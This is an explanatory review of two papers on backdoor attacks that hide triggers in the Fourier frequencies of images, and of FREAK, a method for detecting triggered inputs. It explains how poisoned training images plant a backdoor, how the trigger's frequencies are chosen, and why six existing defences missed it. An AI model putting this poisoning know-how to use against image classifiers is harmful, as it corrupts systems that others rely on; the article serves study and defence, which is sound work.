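# Frequency-domain backdoor attacks and their detection: two papers by Hasan Hammoud and Bernard Ghanem

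## Backdoors, poisoned data and the frequencies in an image

An image classifier is a neural network that assigns each picture to one of a fixed set of classes. A backdoor is a hidden rule, learned in training, that makes the classifier give an attacker's chosen answer whenever a picture contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. Two papers by Hasan Hammoud and Bernard Ghanem of King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST), the second written with Adel Bibi and Philip Torr of the University of Oxford, deal with triggers in an image's frequency components, the regular wave patterns that add up to the image. *Check Your Other Door! Creating Backdoor Attacks in the Frequency Domain* (2021) presents an attack. Hammoud and Ghanem claim that it needs few corrupted training images, reduces accuracy on ordinary pictures little or not at all, is invisible to people and gets past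 several established defences. *Don't FREAK Out* (2023) presents a detection method called FREAK. Hammoud and his colleagues claim that a backdoored classifier reacts to quite different frequencies when a trigger is present. FREAK uses that difference to flag triggered inputs, including some with triggers drawn directly in the pixels.

### Planting a backdoor

Data poisoning is the corruption of training data so that the model trained on it misbehaves. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, credits the first backdoor planted this way to Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*. Their simplest demonstration used small greyscale images of handwritten digits. They copied a random share of the training images, added a bright pixel or a small bright pattern to the bottom-right corner of each copy, gave the copies a false label, and trained the network on the enlarged set. The researchers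 checked that this corner was dark in every clean image, so the bright patch always predicted the false label in the training data. Training strengthens associations that lower the network's error, and this one is easy to learn. Gu and colleagues found filters devoted to the patch in the first layer of the trained network.

In one version of the attack, the false label was always the next digit up. The network got 0.48% of clean test digits wrong, against 0.50% for a network trained on clean data, and gave the false label to more than 99% of digits with the trigger. In a test on street signs, the trigger was a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note, and the network classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. The researchers also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it note on it, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with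 95% confidence.

Papers on backdoors describe an attack with a few standard numbers. The poisoning rate is the share of training images that are poisoned. For example, poisoning 500 of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, gives a rate of 1%. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on images without the trigger, and it is meaningful only when compared with the accuracy of a model trained without poisoned data. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that get the attacker's chosen label. Careful evaluations exclude images that already belong to the chosen class, since a model without a backdoor would give them that label anyway.

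A buyer who tests a model on held-out images measures only its clean accuracy. Those images contain no triggers, so a backdoored model can pass the test no matter how often its backdoor works.

### Who does the poisoning

Attackers who poison data can have very different powers. Gu and colleagues considered a customer who lacks the computers to train a network and hires someone else to do it. The customer sends the network design and the training images, then accepts the finished model if it does well enough on images held back from training. A dishonest trainer can do almost anything, including adding images, changing labels, altering the training settings and even setting the network's weights by hand. Poisoning is then just a convenient way to get the weights the attacker wants. Hammoud and Ghanem adopt this setting for their 2021 attack, where the attacker has both the victim's network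 design and the training set.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, studied a much weaker attacker: an insider or intruder who can only add a few images to a company's training set and knows neither the model nor the rest of the data. Against a face-recognition system with around 600,000 training images, about 50 poisoned ones, a poisoning rate below 0.01%, were enough for an attack success rate above 90%.

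NIST separates the two cases as control over the model and control over the training data. It adds that a backdoor attacker also needs some control over the images given to the finished model, because someone has to add the trigger to them. An attacker who doesn't control the labels has to poison images whose labels stay correct, and that usually takes more images. A low poisoning rate matters most to a contributor, who may get only a few images into the training set, whereas a trainer can poison as many as possible without lowering accuracy on clean images too much.

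### From pixels to waves

The Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of waves, and the inverse transform turns the waves back into the same pixels. For example, a row of four pixels with brightness 10, 12, 10, 12 is the sum of its average, 11, and the wave −1, +1, −1, +1. This wave has size 1 and flips sign at every pixel, which makes it the fastest wave a row of pixels can hold. Such a row can also contain a slower wave that takes all four pixels to complete a cycle, but here its size is zero.

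The row 12, 10, 12, 10 contains the same alternating wave, shifted by one pixel. A wave's strength is called its Fourier magnitude, and its position is called its phase.

Doubling the alternating wave turns the row into 9, 13, 9, 13. Only one frequency has changed, but every pixel has moved by 1. Raising only the last pixel of the original row by 4 gives 10, 12, 10, 16. The average rises to 12, the alternating wave grows to size 2, and a slower wave of size 2 appears. A change to one frequency therefore spreads over all the pixels, and vice versa. Much of the case for frequency triggers, and for looking for triggers among the frequencies, depends on this spreading.

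In a full image the waves run in every direction. For an image x of height H and width W, the component with index (u, v) is

F(u, v) = Σ x(h, w) · e^(−2πi(uh/H + vw/W)),

where the sum runs over all pixels (h, w). Each component is a complex number whose length is the magnitude and whose angle is the phase. A colour image has a red, a green and a blue channel, and each has its own transform. Some researchers use the discrete cosine transform instead, a close relative built from cosines alone and familiar from JPEG compression.

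In a photograph, the low frequencies carry large smooth areas, such as a clear sky or a wall, and the high frequencies carry edges, fine texture and noise. Zeng, Park and colleagues (2021) note in *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers* that the strength of the components in natural images falls roughly with the square of the frequency, so a component at ten times the frequency is about a hundredth as strong. Classifiers can still make good use of the weak high frequencies. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Lopes and colleagues (2019) trained and tested networks on photographs from ImageNet, a large and varied collection, after removing all but the high frequencies. The networks still classified about half of the pictures correctly, although what remained was nearly invisible to people.

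### Fourier heat maps

To find out which frequencies a classifier is sensitive to, Yin and colleagues disturb them one at a time. They build a pattern U(i, j) that consists of a single wave, scaled to an overall strength of 1, and add it to a test image X:

X′ = X + r · v · U(i, j)

Here v sets the strength of the disturbance, and r is +1 or −1 at random. Each colour channel gets its own disturbance. They run the classifier on a batch of disturbed images and record its error rate in cell (i, j) of a grid. They repeat this for every component and colour the grid to make a Fourier heat map, which by convention has the lowest frequencies in the centre. For CIFAR-10 they averaged the errors over 1,000 test images.

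Ordinarily trained networks were highly sensitive to disturbances at all but the lowest frequencies. On ImageNet, some of these disturbances pushed the error rate above 90% without changing the content of the picture. The pattern depends on the training. When Yin and colleagues added random noise to the training images, the networks were far more robust to high-frequency waves but somewhat less robust to the lowest-frequency ones.

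A heat map measures how badly a disturbance at each frequency degrades what a network has already learned, not how readily the network would learn a new signal there. In their 2021 attack, Hammoud and Ghanem place the trigger at the frequencies where a cleanly trained network is most sensitive, on the assumption that a network will also readily learn a new signal at those frequencies.

### Triggers before and after the turn to frequencies

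Every trigger changes both the pixels and the frequencies of an image. A pixel-space trigger is one that the attacker designs in the pixels, as Gu and colleagues did with the corner patch. Chen and colleagues blended a second picture faintly over the whole image, an attack that later papers call Blend.

*A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption* (Barni, Kallas and Tondi, 2019) describes SIG, an attack that adds faint sinusoidal stripes to images of the target class without changing their labels. In traffic sign images 32 pixels wide, the stripes went through six cycles across the image, where the maximum possible is sixteen. Because the labels are correct, the network can learn to classify these images without relying much on the stripes, and Barni and colleagues had to corrupt at least a fifth of the target class to get their results.

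*WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) uses a slight, smooth warping of the image as the trigger instead of adding a pattern. The attacker controls the whole training process. People asked to pick out the altered images misjudged 28% of the images in the WaNet test, and under 8% in the tests of four older attacks.

In April 2021 Zeng and colleagues used the cosine transform to examine eight existing triggers, including Blend and the BadNets patch. All eight left strong traces at high frequencies. A patch leaves them because, as in the four-pixel row, a change in a small spot spreads over all frequencies, including the high ones, where a natural image has almost nothing to mask it. A blend leaves them because the two pictures are unrelated, so neighbouring pixels differ more than they would in either picture alone.

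Zeng and colleagues then trained a detector on clean images and on copies altered with random blocks, noise, shadows and overlays. It caught 98.5% of triggered images on average, although its training data included none of the actual triggers. Half of the test images were clean, so the published accuracies imply that the detector also flagged about 2% of clean images on CIFAR-10 and about 12% on GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs. The researchers also designed smooth triggers without the high-frequency traces, so a defender cannot rely on those traces alone.

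Next, three groups published methods for designing a trigger directly in the frequency domain, all within about three months. Hammoud and Ghanem posted their paper on 12 September 2021, with "Establishing" in the title instead of the current "Creating". In November, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2021) presented FTrojan in *Backdoor Attack through Frequency Domain* and claimed to be "the first to propose backdoor attacks through trojaning the frequency domain". FTrojan divides an image into blocks and alters one middle and one high frequency in each. It changes only the channels that carry colour, not brightness, because the eye is less sensitive to colour.

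In December 2021, Feng, Ma and colleagues introduced *FIBA*, which blends the low-frequency magnitudes of a second image into the first and keeps the first image's phase. The phase holds most of the layout, so objects stay where they were. This let the researchers attack systems that outline a kidney tumour pixel by pixel as well as ones that classify skin lesions. They claimed to be first only in proposing a unified attack across medical imaging tasks.

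Hammoud and Ghanem's paper predates FTrojan. An early version calls the frequency domain "yet unexplored" and presents what is, to the best of their knowledge, the first frequency-based backdoor attack "created by exploiting Fourier heatmaps". This claim holds up well against FTrojan and FIBA if it covers only attacks that use heat maps, since neither does, but it is harder to defend if it covers all frequency-based attacks. SIG's stripes, which Barni and colleagues published in February 2019, are a single frequency component, although they were defined by a formula for pixels. Zeng and colleagues had also shaped triggers by their frequency content five months before Hammoud and Ghanem's paper, though Hammoud and Ghanem count those as visible pixel-space triggers.

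Hammoud and Ghanem had removed the word "first" from the abstract by the time they presented the paper at the British Machine Vision Conference (BMVC) in London in November 2022. They wrote instead that existing attacks either work in the pixels or "naively poison frequencies in the Fourier domain", a criticism of FTrojan and FIBA. Wang, Yao and colleagues also dropped FTrojan's claim to be first when they published the attack at a conference in 2022, in *An Invisible Black-box Backdoor Attack through Frequency Domain*.

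"Naively" is fair if it means that neither rival method measures the model before choosing frequencies, but the choices were not arbitrary. Wang and colleagues paired a high frequency, which is hard to see, with a middle one that is more likely to survive a filter that removes high frequencies. Ignoring the model also helps attackers who have less access. FTrojan requires access only to part of the training data, whereas drawing a heat map requires a trained network to test.

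## The 2021 attack: hiding a trigger in the frequencies a model relies on

The attacker in the 2021 paper is someone the victim has hired to train a network. Most defences at the time looked for triggers in the pixels or in a network's internal activations. Hammoud and Ghanem suspected that these defences would miss a trigger made of frequency components.

### Overwriting frequency components

The trainer first trains an ordinary network on clean images and draws its Fourier heat map. The trainer will then put the trigger in the components that cause the most errors when disturbed. For ResNet18, an 18-layer network, these were 100 of the 1,024 components of a CIFAR-10 image and about 1,000 of the roughly 50,000 components of an ImageNet image.

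The trainer then picks a few training images, overwrites the selected components of each with fixed values, and changes the label to the target class. Each colour channel has its own value. Finally, the trainer trains the victim's network on the whole set, poisoned images included. For one colour channel S of an image, the overwriting step is

S′ = F⁻¹(F(S) ⊙ (1 − M) + A)

F is the Fourier transform and F⁻¹ is its inverse. M is a grid with a 1 at each selected component and a 0 everywhere else, A is a grid with the replacement values at the same positions, and ⊙ multiplies two grids cell by cell. Multiplying by 1 − M sets the selected components to zero, adding A inserts the replacement values, and the inverse transform turns the result back into pixels.

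The earlier row 10, 12, 10, 12 has the alternating wave −1, +1, −1, +1. If the trigger sets this wave to −2, +2, −2, +2, the row becomes 9, 13, 9, 13, and every pixel changes by 1. The same trigger also turns the uniform row 11, 11, 11, 11 into 9, 13, 9, 13, changing every pixel by 2. In the row 12, 10, 12, 10, it changes every pixel by 3, because it replaces the position of the wave as well as its strength.

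The pixel changes therefore differ from image to image, so Hammoud and Ghanem call the trigger dynamic. In the frequency domain, the trigger is as constant as the BadNets corner patch, because every triggered image has the same values at the same frequency components. Hammoud and Ghanem also compare the method to stamping a patch.

### How many images the attack needs

On CIFAR-10, 100 poisoned images (0.2%) gave ResNet18 an attack success rate of 72.31%, and 500 (1%) gave 99.44%. Clean accuracy was 94.14% and 94.38% respectively, compared with 93.92% for the network trained without poisoned data, so the backdoor did not measurably reduce it. The largest fall in clean accuracy in the main results was 1.6 percentage points, for VGG19 on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. The backdoor did not work in that case, so the fall may be due to chance.

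These are the attack success rates that Hammoud and Ghanem report for four of their six networks:

| Poisoned training images | ResNet18 | ResNet50 | DenseNet121 | VGG19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 50 (0.1%) | 1.54% | 53.63% | 86.98% | 0.44% |
| CIFAR-10, 100 (0.2%) | 72.31% | 87.91% | 95.77% | 0.44% |
| CIFAR-10, 200 (0.4%) | 85.05% | 95.38% | 96.48% | 1.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 500 (1%) | 99.44% | 99.34% | 98.70% | 99.39% |
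| ImageNet, about 6,400 (0.5%) | 0.17% | 96.00% | 95.32% | 91.96% |
| ImageNet, about 12,800 (1%) | 87.74% | 98.03% | 98.05% | 96.64% |

With 1% of the images poisoned, the attack had a success rate of at least 87% in every test except VGG19 on CIFAR-100, where the rate was 0.40%. With fewer poisoned images, the results depend heavily on the network. The success rate can also jump suddenly, as it did for ResNet18 on ImageNet, where it rose from almost zero to 87.74% when the number of poisoned images doubled.

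Small differences between these figures mean little because each setting has only one figure, with no measure of how much it varies between training runs. In a variant of the attack that trains one network instead of two, the success rate against ResNet34 on CIFAR-10 fell from 89.89% to 85.05% when the number of poisoned images rose from 200 to 500.

Hammoud and Ghanem conclude that networks without skip connections are harder to backdoor. Skip connections carry a layer's input past the next few layers, and they argue that a faint trigger fades on its way through a network that lacks these connections. VGG19 is the only one of their six networks without them. On CIFAR-10, it resisted an attack with 200 poisoned images, which had a success rate of at least 85% on every other network. On ImageNet, however, poisoning 0.5% of the images gave a success rate of 91.96% on VGG19 but only 0.17% on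 ResNet18, which has skip connections. VGG19 was also less resistant on CIFAR-10 in two further tests with other replacement values, where 200 poisoned images gave success rates of 56.68% and 66.37%. The explanation may be right for small images, but results from a single network without skip connections are not enough to establish it.

The abstract also says that most earlier attacks need more poisoned images or reduce accuracy more. Hammoud and Ghanem compare their attack with seven others on CIFAR-10, using VGG19, but the lowest poisoning rate they test in this comparison is 3%, or 1,500 images. At that rate their attack had a success rate of 99.43%, compared with 99.99% for FTrojan, 99.23% for SIG and 32.86% for WaNet. Their network had the highest clean accuracy, one percentage point above FTrojan's. The comparison doesn't show how the other attacks would do with 100 or 500 poisoned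 images, so it supports the claim about accuracy better than the claim about low poisoning rates, though a low rate matters less to an attacker who trains the model.

### Does the choice of frequencies matter?

Hammoud and Ghanem tested their choice of frequencies by also placing triggers in random components and in the least sensitive ones. With ResNet18 on ImageNet at a poisoning rate of 1%, the attack's success rate was 87.74% using the most sensitive components, and 53.91% and 56.88% using two random selections. At a poisoning rate of 2%, it was 98.01% using the most sensitive components, and 60.49% and 66.11% using the random selections.

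The triggers in this comparison changed the pixels by about the same amount overall, but the random selections covered about 0.5% of all components and the sensitive selection covered 1.99%. Some of the sensitive selection's advantage may therefore come from using about four times as many components. The least sensitive components gave erratic results. One selection of them had a success rate of 0.31% at a poisoning rate of 1% and 92.81% at 2%, although it changed the pixels about six times as much as the sensitive selection did.

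Another experiment suggests that an attacker may not need to measure the victim's own network. Hammoud and Ghanem poisoned ResNet18's CIFAR-10 training images with triggers designed for other networks. With 200 poisoned images, these triggers worked at least as well as ResNet18's own. The trigger for WideResNet34 had a success rate of 93.63%, and those for ResNet34 and VGG19 each had 95.16%. ResNet18's own trigger had 85.05% in the main results, and 90.11% and 92.08% with other replacement values.

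The comparison is unreliable at lower poisoning rates because the labels for the lowest rates in the table of borrowed triggers are probably misaligned. The table's 0% row lists three different clean accuracies, where one would expect a single unpoisoned network. As labeled, VGG19's trigger gave 50.77% with 50 images, against 1.54% for ResNet18's own. If the 50.77% belongs to 100 images instead, ResNet18's own trigger did better, with 72.31%.

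The two experiments are compatible if different networks are sensitive to many of the same frequencies. This is plausible, since Yin and colleagues found ordinarily trained networks sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. Choosing sensitive frequencies would then help the attacker, but which network they used to find them would matter little. In *BadViM*, Wu and Zhang (2025) choose trigger frequencies in a similar way for a newer type of network, but they combine this with a second technique, so their high success rates don't show how much the choice of frequencies contributes.

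Hammoud and Ghanem also favor the sensitive components because using them changes the network's heat map less. A trigger in random components left spots of new sensitivity scattered over the map, and one in the least sensitive components made the network far more sensitive overall. BadNets and Blend also changed the map a good deal, whereas the proposed attack left it close to a clean network's. Hammoud and Ghanem suggest that defenders could look for backdoors by inspecting heat maps, but they compare the maps only by eye and give no detection rates. The defender would also need a clean network's map for comparison, which a customer who has paid someone else to do the training is unlikely to have.

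### How visible is the trigger?

Hammoud and Ghanem measure how visible a trigger is with three standard scores. One is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which expresses the root-mean-square pixel error e in decibels as 20 · log₁₀(255/e), so a higher value means a smaller error. The trigger for ResNet18 on ImageNet scored 47.26 dB, an error of about 1.1 grey levels on a scale from 0 to 255. FTrojan's trigger scored 44.87 dB, or about 1.5 levels, and FIBA's scored 18.05 dB, or about 32.

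The second score, SSIM, compares the local structure of two images and equals 1 when they are identical. Hammoud and Ghanem's attack scored 0.9998 and FTrojan scored 0.9942. The third, LPIPS, uses a trained neural network to estimate how different two images look to people, and lower is better. Hammoud and Ghanem claim the lowest LPIPS of all the attacks they compare, but this holds for only two of their five ImageNet networks. FTrojan scored 0.0005. The triggers for DenseNet121 (0.0001) and ResNet34 (0.0004) scored lower, while those for ResNet18 (0.0006), VGG19 (0.0008) and ResNet50 (0.0009) scored higher.

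Differences this small hardly matter in practice, and an error of about one grey level is very hard to see. The conference poster goes further, calling the attack "completely imperceptible". Hammoud and Ghanem support this claim only with the scores, whereas Nguyen and Tran asked people to pick out WaNet's altered images.

### Six defences that missed the backdoor

Hammoud and Ghanem ran six existing defences against their backdoored networks, and all six failed. Two of them examine the finished network:

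- Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest pattern that sends images to each class and flags the network if one class needs an unusually small pattern. The search favours patterns confined to a few pixels, so it tends to miss a faint trigger spread over the whole image. *Checkerboard* (2026) gives this explanation for a different trigger of that kind, which scored 0.96 on CIFAR-10 where the threshold for an alarm is 2.
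- Pruning removes the neurons that are least active on clean images, in the hope that the backdoor depends on them. Hammoud and Ghanem believe that a faint trigger affects most of the network's weights instead of a few neurons. In their test, the backdoor kept working even after pruning had severely reduced clean accuracy.

Two others examine the images given to the network:

- Grad-CAM maps the regions of an image that most influence the network's answer, and some defences use it to find a trigger and paint over it. A trigger that covers the whole image has no region of its own, and in the published examples the network's focus hardly moved.
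- STRIP blends an incoming image with clean ones and raises an alarm if the network's answer stays the same. The frequency trigger probably doesn't survive the blending. For example, an equal blend of the triggered row 9, 13, 9, 13 with the uniform row 11, 11, 11, 11 gives 10, 12, 10, 12, which halves the alternating wave.

The last two look for poisoned images in the training set:

- Activation clustering sorts the network's internal responses to the images of each class into two groups, expecting the poisoned images to form a group of their own. They did not. On ResNet18, the score for how cleanly the groups separate was 0.322 for the target class and between 0.318 and 0.363 for the other nine.
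- Spectral signatures looks for images whose internal responses are statistical outliers within their class, and the poisoned images did not stand out enough. It caught 6% of them on DenseNet121, 45% on ResNet34 and 33% on ResNet50, where the usual standard for success is 90%. It also flagged 6% to 7% of the clean images, so on DenseNet121 it did no better than chance.

The failures of activation clustering and spectral signatures have little bearing on the threat the paper describes, because both methods need the poisoned training set, which a dishonest trainer would keep private. These failures matter more to someone who trains a network on images from other people.

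Spectral signatures also misses backdoors that don't use chosen frequencies. Abad, Krček and colleagues (*SoK*, 2025) tested it and other defences against five attacks, including BadNets and WaNet, and found that it often left the backdoor active. Its failure against the 2021 attack is therefore weak evidence that frequency triggers are especially hard to find. The results for pruning and STRIP are more useful for comparison with later work, because Abad and colleagues found that both were among the three most popular baselines in 183 papers on backdoor defences.

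### Compression and autoencoders

Hammoud and Ghanem propose two defences that alter the frequencies of every image before the network classifies it. One is JPEG compression, which discards fine detail. The other is an autoencoder, a neural network that converts an image into a compact code and rebuilds it, losing some detail.

JPEG compression and the autoencoder both disabled the backdoor on CIFAR-10, reducing the attack success rate to about zero. Clean accuracy also fell, from about 94% to 86.91% with JPEG and 83.15% with the autoencoder. These figures come from the FREAK paper; the supplement to the 2021 paper has several of them in the wrong columns.

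Compression threatens many other faint triggers. Li, Chen and Chen (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks under Lossy Compression*, found that many of them depend on weak high-frequency components, which compression tends to remove. FIBA puts its trigger in the low frequencies, and its success rate was still 92.85% after JPEG compression and 71.43% after the autoencoder.

These success rates may come from very small samples. All the rates that Hammoud and colleagues report for JPEG and the autoencoder are multiples of one fourteenth, so FIBA's 92.85% could be 13 images out of 14. With a sample of 14, an observed success rate of zero would still be compatible with a true rate of more than 10%. The 2021 paper further supports the JPEG result with a graph that shows the success rate dropping to almost zero as compression increases.

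Hammoud and Ghanem also report that an attacker who anticipates these two defences can design an attack that largely withstands them. Hammoud and colleagues give this weakness as one reason for a method like FREAK, which tries to recognise triggered inputs and leaves other images unaltered. Another reason they give is that existing defences can reduce accuracy on clean images.

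## FREAK: detecting triggered inputs by what the model reacts to

FREAK measures which frequencies of an image the network's output depends on, whereas the detector that Zeng and colleagues trained in 2021 looks for a trigger using only the image's cosine transform. Hammoud and Ghanem had pointed out in their 2021 paper that an attacker can give the trigger any values, so simply inspecting an image's Fourier transform may not reveal it.

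### Which frequencies matter for one image

FREAK starts from a gradient, the rate at which one quantity changes when another changes slightly. For an image x, let s(x) be the network's score for the class it ranks highest. The gradient at the frequency (u, v) is

g(u, v) = ∂s(x) / ∂|F(u, v)|

where |F(u, v)| is the Fourier magnitude. For example, the alternating wave in the row 10, 12, 10, 12 has size 1. Strengthening it to 1.1, with everything else held fixed, gives 9.9, 12.1, 9.9, 12.1. If this raises the top score from 7.0 to 7.2, the gradient at that frequency is about 0.2/0.1 = 2.

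A computer can find the gradients for all frequencies at once by working backwards through the network. This requires the network's weights. A customer who has bought a finished network has them, but someone who only sends images to an online service does not.

Hammoud and colleagues modelled the calculation on Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM identifies influential regions of an image, so it missed the 2021 attack's trigger, which is spread across the whole image. In the frequency domain, however, that trigger is confined to the components that the attacker overwrote.

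The 2021 attack also left the network's Fourier heat map almost unchanged, but FREAK could still expose it because it measures frequency sensitivity on individual inputs. A heat map averages the network's errors over many clean images, and a backdoor is meant to have no effect on those. FREAK computes a gradient for a single input. If that input carries the trigger, the top score is normally the score of the attacker's class, and it depends at least partly on the trigger. The network can therefore react to unusual frequencies whenever the trigger is present, even if its heat map is ordinary.

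To check this, Hammoud and colleagues marked the 1,000 most sensitive frequencies for clean and triggered images and found that the positions "differ drastically". When they reduced FREAK's measurements to two dimensions, a straight line separated the clean images from the triggered ones for the 2021 attack, FTrojan, FIBA and BadNets. A defender can't draw that line without examples of triggered images, so FREAK uses only clean images and flags any input whose measurements look unusual compared with theirs.

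### From gradients to an alarm

The procedure for ImageNet has five steps:

1. For each image, FREAK marks the 5,000 frequencies with the largest gradients, about a tenth of the total, and ignores the rest.
2. It counts the marks in blocks of 12 by 12 frequencies, which turns scattered points into a coarse map.
3. It averages the maps of 32 clean images to get a reference map.
4. It measures how far the maps of another 128 clean images are from the reference map, and fits a Gaussian, or bell curve, to the 128 distances.
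5. For a new input, it measures the distance in the same way and calculates how likely that distance is under the Gaussian. If the likelihood is too unusual, it flags the input.

The first step keeps the positions of the gradients but not their sizes. Taken literally, the published formula also ignores large negative gradients, which mark frequencies where a stronger wave would lower the top score. It selects only the frequencies where a stronger wave would raise that score the most.

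The distance in the fourth step is the Wasserstein distance, also known as the earth mover's distance. It is the least work needed to turn one map into the other by moving marks, where work is the number of marks moved times the distance they move. Suppose a row of four blocks in the reference map contains 5, 0, 0, 0 marks. Turning this into 0, 5, 0, 0 means moving five marks one block, and turning it into 0, 0, 0, 5 means moving them three blocks, which is three times the work. A block-by-block comparison would rate the two changes as equally large. Every map contains 5,000 marks, so none are left over.

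Reducing each image to a single number makes the method simple but loses information, because two maps can differ from the reference in different ways and still be equally far from it. A triggered input goes undetected if its distance from the reference is typical of clean images, even when its map looks nothing like theirs.

### Detection rates on ImageNet

Hammoud and colleagues tested FREAK on ResNet18 networks trained on ImageNet. For the three frequency attacks, they chose settings that gave a success rate above 95%. They describe the test set as 5,000 triggered and 5,000 clean images. The detection rate is the share of triggered inputs that FREAK flagged, and the false-alarm rate is the share of clean inputs that it flagged.

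| Attack | Trigger designed in | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 attack | frequencies | 99.25% | 1.56% |
| FTrojan | frequencies | 100.00% | 1.39% |
| FIBA | frequencies | 90.15% | 5.31% |
| BadNets | pixels | 96.60% | 2.73% |
| SIG | pixels | 84.51% | 4.74% |
| Blend | pixels | 9.11% | 3.91% |
| WaNet | pixels | 2.34% | 1.95% |

The 2021 attack was faint in this test, with an average error of less than one grey level, but FREAK still caught nearly all of the triggered inputs. Detection rates for the three frequency attacks were similar on ResNet34, at 99.61%, 99.80% and 91.20%, though the false-alarm rates for FTrojan and FIBA rose to 4.29% and 7.31%.

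Hammoud and colleagues attribute the lower detection rate for FIBA to its use of low frequencies, which a clean network normally relies on too. This makes sense, since Yin and colleagues found that natural images are concentrated in the low frequencies. The 2021 attack need not be hard to detect for the same reason, even though its trigger sits where a clean network's heat map shows the most sensitivity. The heat map measures the errors caused by a sizeable disturbance, while the gradient describes the effect of a tiny change in one image, so the frequencies that rank highest on one may not rank highest on the other.

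The FTrojan result suggests that FREAK does more than locate the trigger. The settings for this test list only two trigger frequencies, and two marks out of 5,000 could hardly change the distance, so the network's sensitivity must have shifted at many other frequencies too. Hammoud and colleagues had expected the network to attend to the poisoned frequencies, but that can't fully explain this result.

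For pixel-space triggers, the results range from very good to useless. FREAK flagged images with the WaNet trigger barely more often than clean ones. The paper says it will discuss the failures on WaNet and Blend under its limitations, but it doesn't explain them there. FREAK may fail on WaNet because warping moves parts of the image slightly, which tends to change the phases of the waves more than their strengths, and FREAK measures sensitivity only to the strengths. The failure on Blend is more puzzling, because Zeng and colleagues found that Blend leaves strong high-frequency traces in the image, but such traces evidently don't guarantee an unusual distance in FREAK.

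SIG did much better. Hammoud and colleagues suggest this is because its stripes have a high frequency, but that depends on a setting they don't report. The six cycles that Barni and colleagues used on small traffic sign images would be a low frequency in an ImageNet image 224 pixels wide, where the maximum is 112 cycles. A simpler explanation is that SIG's trigger is a single wave, much like a frequency trigger.

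### How far to trust the rates

The published rates don't fit the stated sample sizes well. With 5,000 images, every rate should be a multiple of 0.02%, but nine of the fourteen in the table are not. Averaging over batches of unequal size could explain that. In the supplement, where Hammoud and colleagues vary FREAK's settings, 16 of the 20 false-alarm rates for the 2021 attack and FTrojan are multiples of 1/256 to two decimal places, which such averaging would not explain.

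This suggests that they measured many of the rates on only 256 images. In that case, the 1.56% false-alarm rate for the 2021 attack would come from four images, and the true rate could be from about 0.4% to 4%. The difference between the 2021 attack and WaNet is far too large to be due to chance, but small differences in the false-alarm rates could be.

The paper also gives two poisoning rates, 5% in the description of the setup and 10% in the section on frequency attacks. On ImageNet these would be about 64,000 and 128,000 images, five and ten times what the 2021 attack needed for a high success rate on the same type of network. Hammoud and colleagues did not test FREAK at low poisoning rates, where the network might react less distinctly to the trigger. An attacker who can contribute only a few images would be limited to such rates.

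Other gaps make the results harder to judge. Hammoud and colleagues give no detection rates for other detectors under the same conditions, and none for FREAK on CIFAR-10. They give no false-alarm rate for a network without a backdoor, although a defender doesn't know in advance whether a network has one. They also didn't test an attacker who anticipates FREAK, although Hammoud and Ghanem had tested attackers who anticipate JPEG compression and the autoencoder. They acknowledge that they tested only a fraction of pixel-space attacks, and that another distance might work better than Wasserstein.

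When triggers are rare, most alarms can be false even if the false-alarm rate is low. Suppose one input in 1,000 carries the trigger of the 2021 attack. Out of 100,000 inputs, FREAK would catch 99 of the 100 triggered ones and also flag about 1,560 clean ones, so about 94% of its alarms would be false. This may be acceptable if a person can review the flagged images, but less so if the system rejects them automatically.

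### Where the threshold falls

The number α sets how unusual an input must be before FREAK flags it. FREAK calculates the log-likelihood of each of the 128 clean distances. It flags a new input if the log-likelihood of its distance is more than α standard deviations from the average of these values. All the main results use α = 1.

This sounds like a rule that flags anything more than one standard deviation from the mean distance, but it works differently. Let z be an input's distance from the reference map, measured in standard deviations above or below the mean of the clean distances. Its log-likelihood is

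L = C − z²/2

where C is the same for every input. If the clean distances follow a Gaussian, z² has an average of 1 and a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The average of L is therefore C − 0.5 and its standard deviation is about 0.71. An input has an unusually low log-likelihood when

z² > 1 + 1.41α

For α = 1, the rule flags inputs with z above 1.55 or below −1.55, which includes about 12% of clean images. The rule also flags inputs whose log-likelihood is unusually high, but L is never more than 0.5 above its average, so that can't happen here.

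Across the main tests and the supplement, the reported false-alarm rates at α = 1 range from 1.39% to 8.98%. All are below 12%, which is possible only if the real distances are not Gaussian. A few clean images with very large distances would have this effect, because they would increase the standard deviations and move the threshold outwards, leaving most other clean images inside it.

The supplement's results for higher values of α fit this explanation. A Gaussian would give false-alarm rates of about 5% at α = 2 and 1% at α = 4. The reported rates for the three frequency attacks are still below this prediction at α = 2 (0.78% to 2.96%) but close to it at α = 4 (0.39% to 1.25%). With FTrojan, the rate stayed at 1.17% when α rose from 2 to 4, as would happen if the remaining false alarms came from a few images far from the rest.

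A defender therefore can't infer the false-alarm rate from α alone and has to measure it on further clean images. *Checkerboard* later tested FREAK with 160 clean images for calibration and found false-alarm rates of 13.86% on CIFAR-10 and 6.79% on a subset of ImageNet.

Raising α reduces false alarms but can let many more triggered inputs through. The drop in detection is small for the 2021 attack, with a rate of 96.09% even at α = 4. For FIBA, the rate falls from 90.15% at α = 1 to 81.49% at α = 2 and 65.00% at α = 4. A defender who doesn't know which trigger to expect can't tell how much raising α will reduce detection.

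FREAK's other settings matter less. Using more clean images made little difference, which is useful for a defender who has only a few. Hammoud and colleagues compared marking 2,500 frequencies with marking 7,500 and concluded that marking more lowers both the false-alarm rate and the detection rate. However, the standard setting of 5,000 had a lower false-alarm rate than either for all three frequency attacks, and the highest detection rate for FIBA. This could be chance, but if they chose 5,000 after seeing such results, the main figures somewhat overstate how well FREAK would work in practice, because a real defender has no triggered images to tune on.

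### Removing the trigger instead

Detection leaves the trigger in the image. *SemPurify* (2026) points out that this limits what a defender can do with the flagged input. Purification instead tries to remove the trigger so that the network can classify the image correctly.

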